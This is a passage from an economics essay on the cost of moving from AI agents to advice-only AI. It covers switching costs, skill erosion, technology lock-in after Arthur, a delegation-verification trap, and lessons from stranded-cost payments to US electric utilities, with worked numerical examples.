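Δ is the immediate gain from switching, and κ is the cost of switching. L is the difference in the later value of what each choice leaves behind, such as skills, and γ discounts L for the delay. Switching costs can create "inaction regions", where it is best to keep the present arrangement, and the range from 20.4 to 34 is one. Moving to agents would cost a company with advice-only AI 48, and moving back would cost a company with agents 20, so in this range each keeps what it has.

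L matters because a company can take a task away from an agent in a day, but its staff may no longer be good at the task. Heydari cites an experiment in which students did better while they had an ordinary GPT-4 interface, but worse than a control group once they lost it. A tutoring version of the same model largely prevented this. If the company's staff needed time to relearn their work, advice-only AI might earn only 40 in its first year instead of 70. The agents' lead would then rise from 170 to 200, and the harm at which the company is indifferent would rise from 34 to 40.

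Heydari also separates lost skill from lost effort. A clerk who has stopped checking invoices because the agent is usually right may still know how to check them, and changing her duties could be enough to get her checking again. If she has forgotten how, she will need practice, which costs more.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models the same problem across a whole population. Experts adopt AI only when AI-assisted work yields more than their unaided work. A population that relies on AI returns to independent work only if the people working without AI relearn enough skill before they switch back to it. Two populations with the same average skill and the same share of AI users can reach opposite outcomes, depending on who holds the expertise. The model treats people as otherwise identical and uses no real data. It compares AI with unaided work,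 so it probably overstates how hard it would be to move to advice-only AI, which still leaves people to carry out the tasks.

Other switching costs come from changing suppliers. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) lists reasons why companies that use agents to write their software may find this hard: proprietary interfaces, data arranged for one system, adapted processes, acquired skills and complementary tools. A company could avoid many of these costs by keeping its supplier and blocking the tools that take actions, as GitHub's read-only mode already does.

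### When other companies have chosen too

The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gets more value from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it. A railway that changed its gauge alone, even to a better one, would have to unload its trains wherever its track met a neighbor's. Networks that use BGP have a similar problem.

A company that stopped using agents would face this only where others insisted on dealing with agents. For instance, a trucking company would lose customers who accept bids only from agents.

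In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur modeled how such benefits can decide which technology a whole market adopts. In his model, organizations arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, each of which becomes more valuable as more organizations adopt it. Some organizations naturally prefer one technology, and some prefer the other.

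Suppose hospitals naturally prefer advice-only AI, and each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to the value of whatever it chose:

value of agents = 60 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of agents

value of advice-only AI = 70 + 0.5 × earlier adopters of advice-only AI

Once agents are more than 20 adopters ahead, hospitals choose agents too. Organizations that always preferred agents keep choosing them, so the lead keeps growing. Arthur calls this lock-in. The winner may not be the better technology in the long run, and chance can decide which one gets ahead. He imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. A dog running into the road at the right moment could help decide which side everyone ends up using.

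In the case closest to stranded assets, people adopt a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, users and supporting equipment have adapted to it. Arthur considers this case the most common in practice and gives the narrow gauge of British railways as an example. A serious accident involving agents could change conditions in this way after companies had built their payment systems and work routines around agents.

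The model probably exaggerates the problem for advice-only AI, because the two technologies share a lot, including search tools. If 40% of the benefit from each adopter carries over, the same share as in the company's assets, each adopter in the agents' lead is worth only 0.3 to agents. Hospitals then keep choosing advice-only AI until agents lead by 34 adopters.

The benefits may also level off, since the thousandth supplier to support agents probably adds less than the tenth. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market when this happens. They can also coexist when they suit different users, as two kinds of cotton-spinning machine did until the 1920s.

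If agents did lock in, small subsidies for advice-only AI would be useless. Suppose agents lead by 100 and the next 67 adopters are all hospitals. With the shared benefits included, agents are worth

0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20

more to the first hospital, so an offer of 10 to each hospital would persuade none of them. But each hospital that chose advice-only AI would shrink the gap by 0.3. A government could pay the first hospital slightly more than 20 and each later one 0.3 less, for a total of about 680. After the 67th, hospitals would choose advice-only AI without help. The flat offer would have needed a budget of 670 and achieved nothing.

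*The partial adoption trap* (2026), a model of why doctors may adopt health AI only halfheartedly, reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends concentrating subsidies on a first group of adopters instead of spreading them over everyone.

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that beliefs about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. Such beliefs could instead help advice-only AI if a government announced a credible date for a ban on agents, since few companies would want to build for agents just before the ban.

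### A version in which quality falls

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's equation to people who hand work to AI and barely check the results. The value of a way of working is

U = P(n) ÷ C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, n is the number of people working that way, and r is the benefit from each of them. In Arthur's version everything except the last term is constant. Hila lets quality fall once enough people delegate, because unchecked errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

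Suppose 1,000 people delegate this way, and r is 0.1. Quality has fallen from 80 to 40, and the effort is 2. Careful work has a quality of 90 and takes an effort of 3.

| | Value to each person |
|---|---|
| Everyone delegates | 40 ÷ 2 + 100 = 120 |
| One person leaves to work carefully | 90 ÷ 3 + 0.1 ≈ 30 |
| Everyone works carefully | 90 ÷ 3 + 100 = 130 |

Everyone would be better off if all worked carefully, but anyone who started alone would be worse off. With these numbers, a professional body could solve this by getting everyone to change at once, because nobody would then want to go back. Hila fears a harder problem, a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by delegating, no matter what the others do. Rules would then need constant enforcement, for example through audits and penalties.

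People could still fall into this trap with advice-only AI. Hila writes about how carefully people check AI's work, and a clerk who accepts every recommendation without checking it has delegated her judgment even if she places the orders herself.

### Owners who defend their assets

Companies that own agent infrastructure could also try to keep advice-only AI out through politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) imagines AI companies, their workers, service firms and infrastructure providers forming a powerful bloc to defend the AI systems they depend on. He finds it equally plausible that people who lose jobs or independence will organize against them. This is speculation, but it suggests that both sides would lobby.

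Some owners would also have more at stake than others. A start-up that sells only agent IDs would have far more at stake than a card network. Data centers can run either kind of AI, so their owners would have less at stake than their enormous spending suggests. Scientist AI would need data centers too, since Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer and more accurate with more computing power. But agents may use more computing power overall than advice-only AI, because they work overnight and retry failed steps without waiting for anyone. If so, a turn to advice-only AI would leave some data centers with spare capacity, which might lead their owners to oppose it.

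The American electricity industry shows what owners of stranded assets can win. Until the 1990s, state regulators set most private utilities' prices high enough to cover their costs. Many states then decided to let other companies compete. Prices looked likely to fall, which would leave utilities with expensive nuclear plants or long contracts for costly power unable to recover what they had spent. *Electric Utilities* (Cohen 1998), a Congressional Budget Office paper, reported that most estimates of these "stranded costs" were between $100 billion and $200 billion.

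Large industrial customers wanted competition so they could stop paying for the utilities' nuclear mistakes. According to The American Prospect's *Power Play* (2001), the utilities threatened to fight in court for as long as possible against any plan that did not fully repay them. Cohen found that the dispute was holding up deregulation in many states.

Most states that went ahead with restructuring planned to repay utilities 100% of their stranded costs, and the others aimed for nearly that much (Borenstein and Bushnell, 2015, *The U.S. Electricity Industry After 20 Years of Restructuring*). Customers generally paid through extra charges on their bills, so they covered much of what they had hoped to avoid. The utilities' stranded assets delayed competition in these states but did not prevent it.

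### Who would pay if a law required the switch

A law against AI that acts would take the decision away from the company in the five-year example. It would lose 170, the full lead that agents have after it has built for them. Suppose the government repaid the 48 it had spent on agent-only assets and the 20 it cost to switch. After subtracting the 80 it originally spent, the company would have

330 + 68 − 80 = 318,

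exactly what it would have earned if the law had come before it built anything. It would still miss the extra 102 that agents would have brought, but so would a company that had never invested in them.

Whether it deserves the 68 is mainly a question of fairness. Cohen concluded that repaying past costs would have little effect on efficiency if the payment didn't depend on what a utility did next. The utilities mainly argued that they had a bargain with regulators. They had agreed to serve every customer at prices set by the state, and in return they expected to recover their costs. Regulators had approved most of the plants and ordered some of them. The Clinton administration added that regulation had prevented utilities from earning high returns, so it was unfair to expose them to unusually low ones.

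Most owners of agent infrastructure have a much weaker claim to repayment than utilities had. They chose to invest, could keep whatever they earned, and had no guaranteed prices. Opponents of repaying utilities said the companies had seen deregulation coming for years, and investors in agents have likewise had public warnings about AI that acts. A company might have a stronger claim if a government required it to install agent IDs and then banned the agents. Cohen similarly finds a stronger case for repaying costs that governments had imposed on utilities than for repaying the costs of nuclear plants that utilities had more freedom to refuse.

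Shareholders would therefore probably bear most of the loss. Taxpayers would bear some of it, because companies can usually deduct losses from taxable profits. At a tax rate of 25%, writing off 48 would save a profitable company 12, if it hadn't already deducted the cost. Customers would pay only where companies could raise prices, which is harder in a competitive market than it was for a utility with a monopoly.

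If a government did decide to pay, how it paid would matter:

- Paying owners for each transaction their agents handled would keep agents running. Cohen warned that payments tied to the amount of power produced could keep inefficient plants open.
- Promising full repayment in advance would encourage companies to go on building for agents, since developers in Xie's model invest more when they expect to keep more of the return.
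- Charging only the companies that leave agents would protect the existing system. Michigan charged electricity customers who changed suppliers. A similar fee of 10 would raise the harm at which the company in the example is indifferent from 34 to 36.

California ran into another danger when it froze the prices customers paid, expecting utilities to buy power for less and use the difference to pay off their stranded costs. In 2000, wholesale power prices rose sharply above the frozen price, and one of the largest utilities went bankrupt.

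Estimates of the loss can also be badly wrong. Borenstein and Bushnell write that by 2007 many of the supposedly stranded nuclear and coal plants were extremely profitable, because natural gas prices had driven up electricity prices. An unused payment system for agents might likewise find new customers. To avoid paying too much, a government could have owners sell their assets and repay only the shortfall, as California and Massachusetts did with some power plants. This could be expensive for software, because a system that is still useful to its owner may attract almost no bids.
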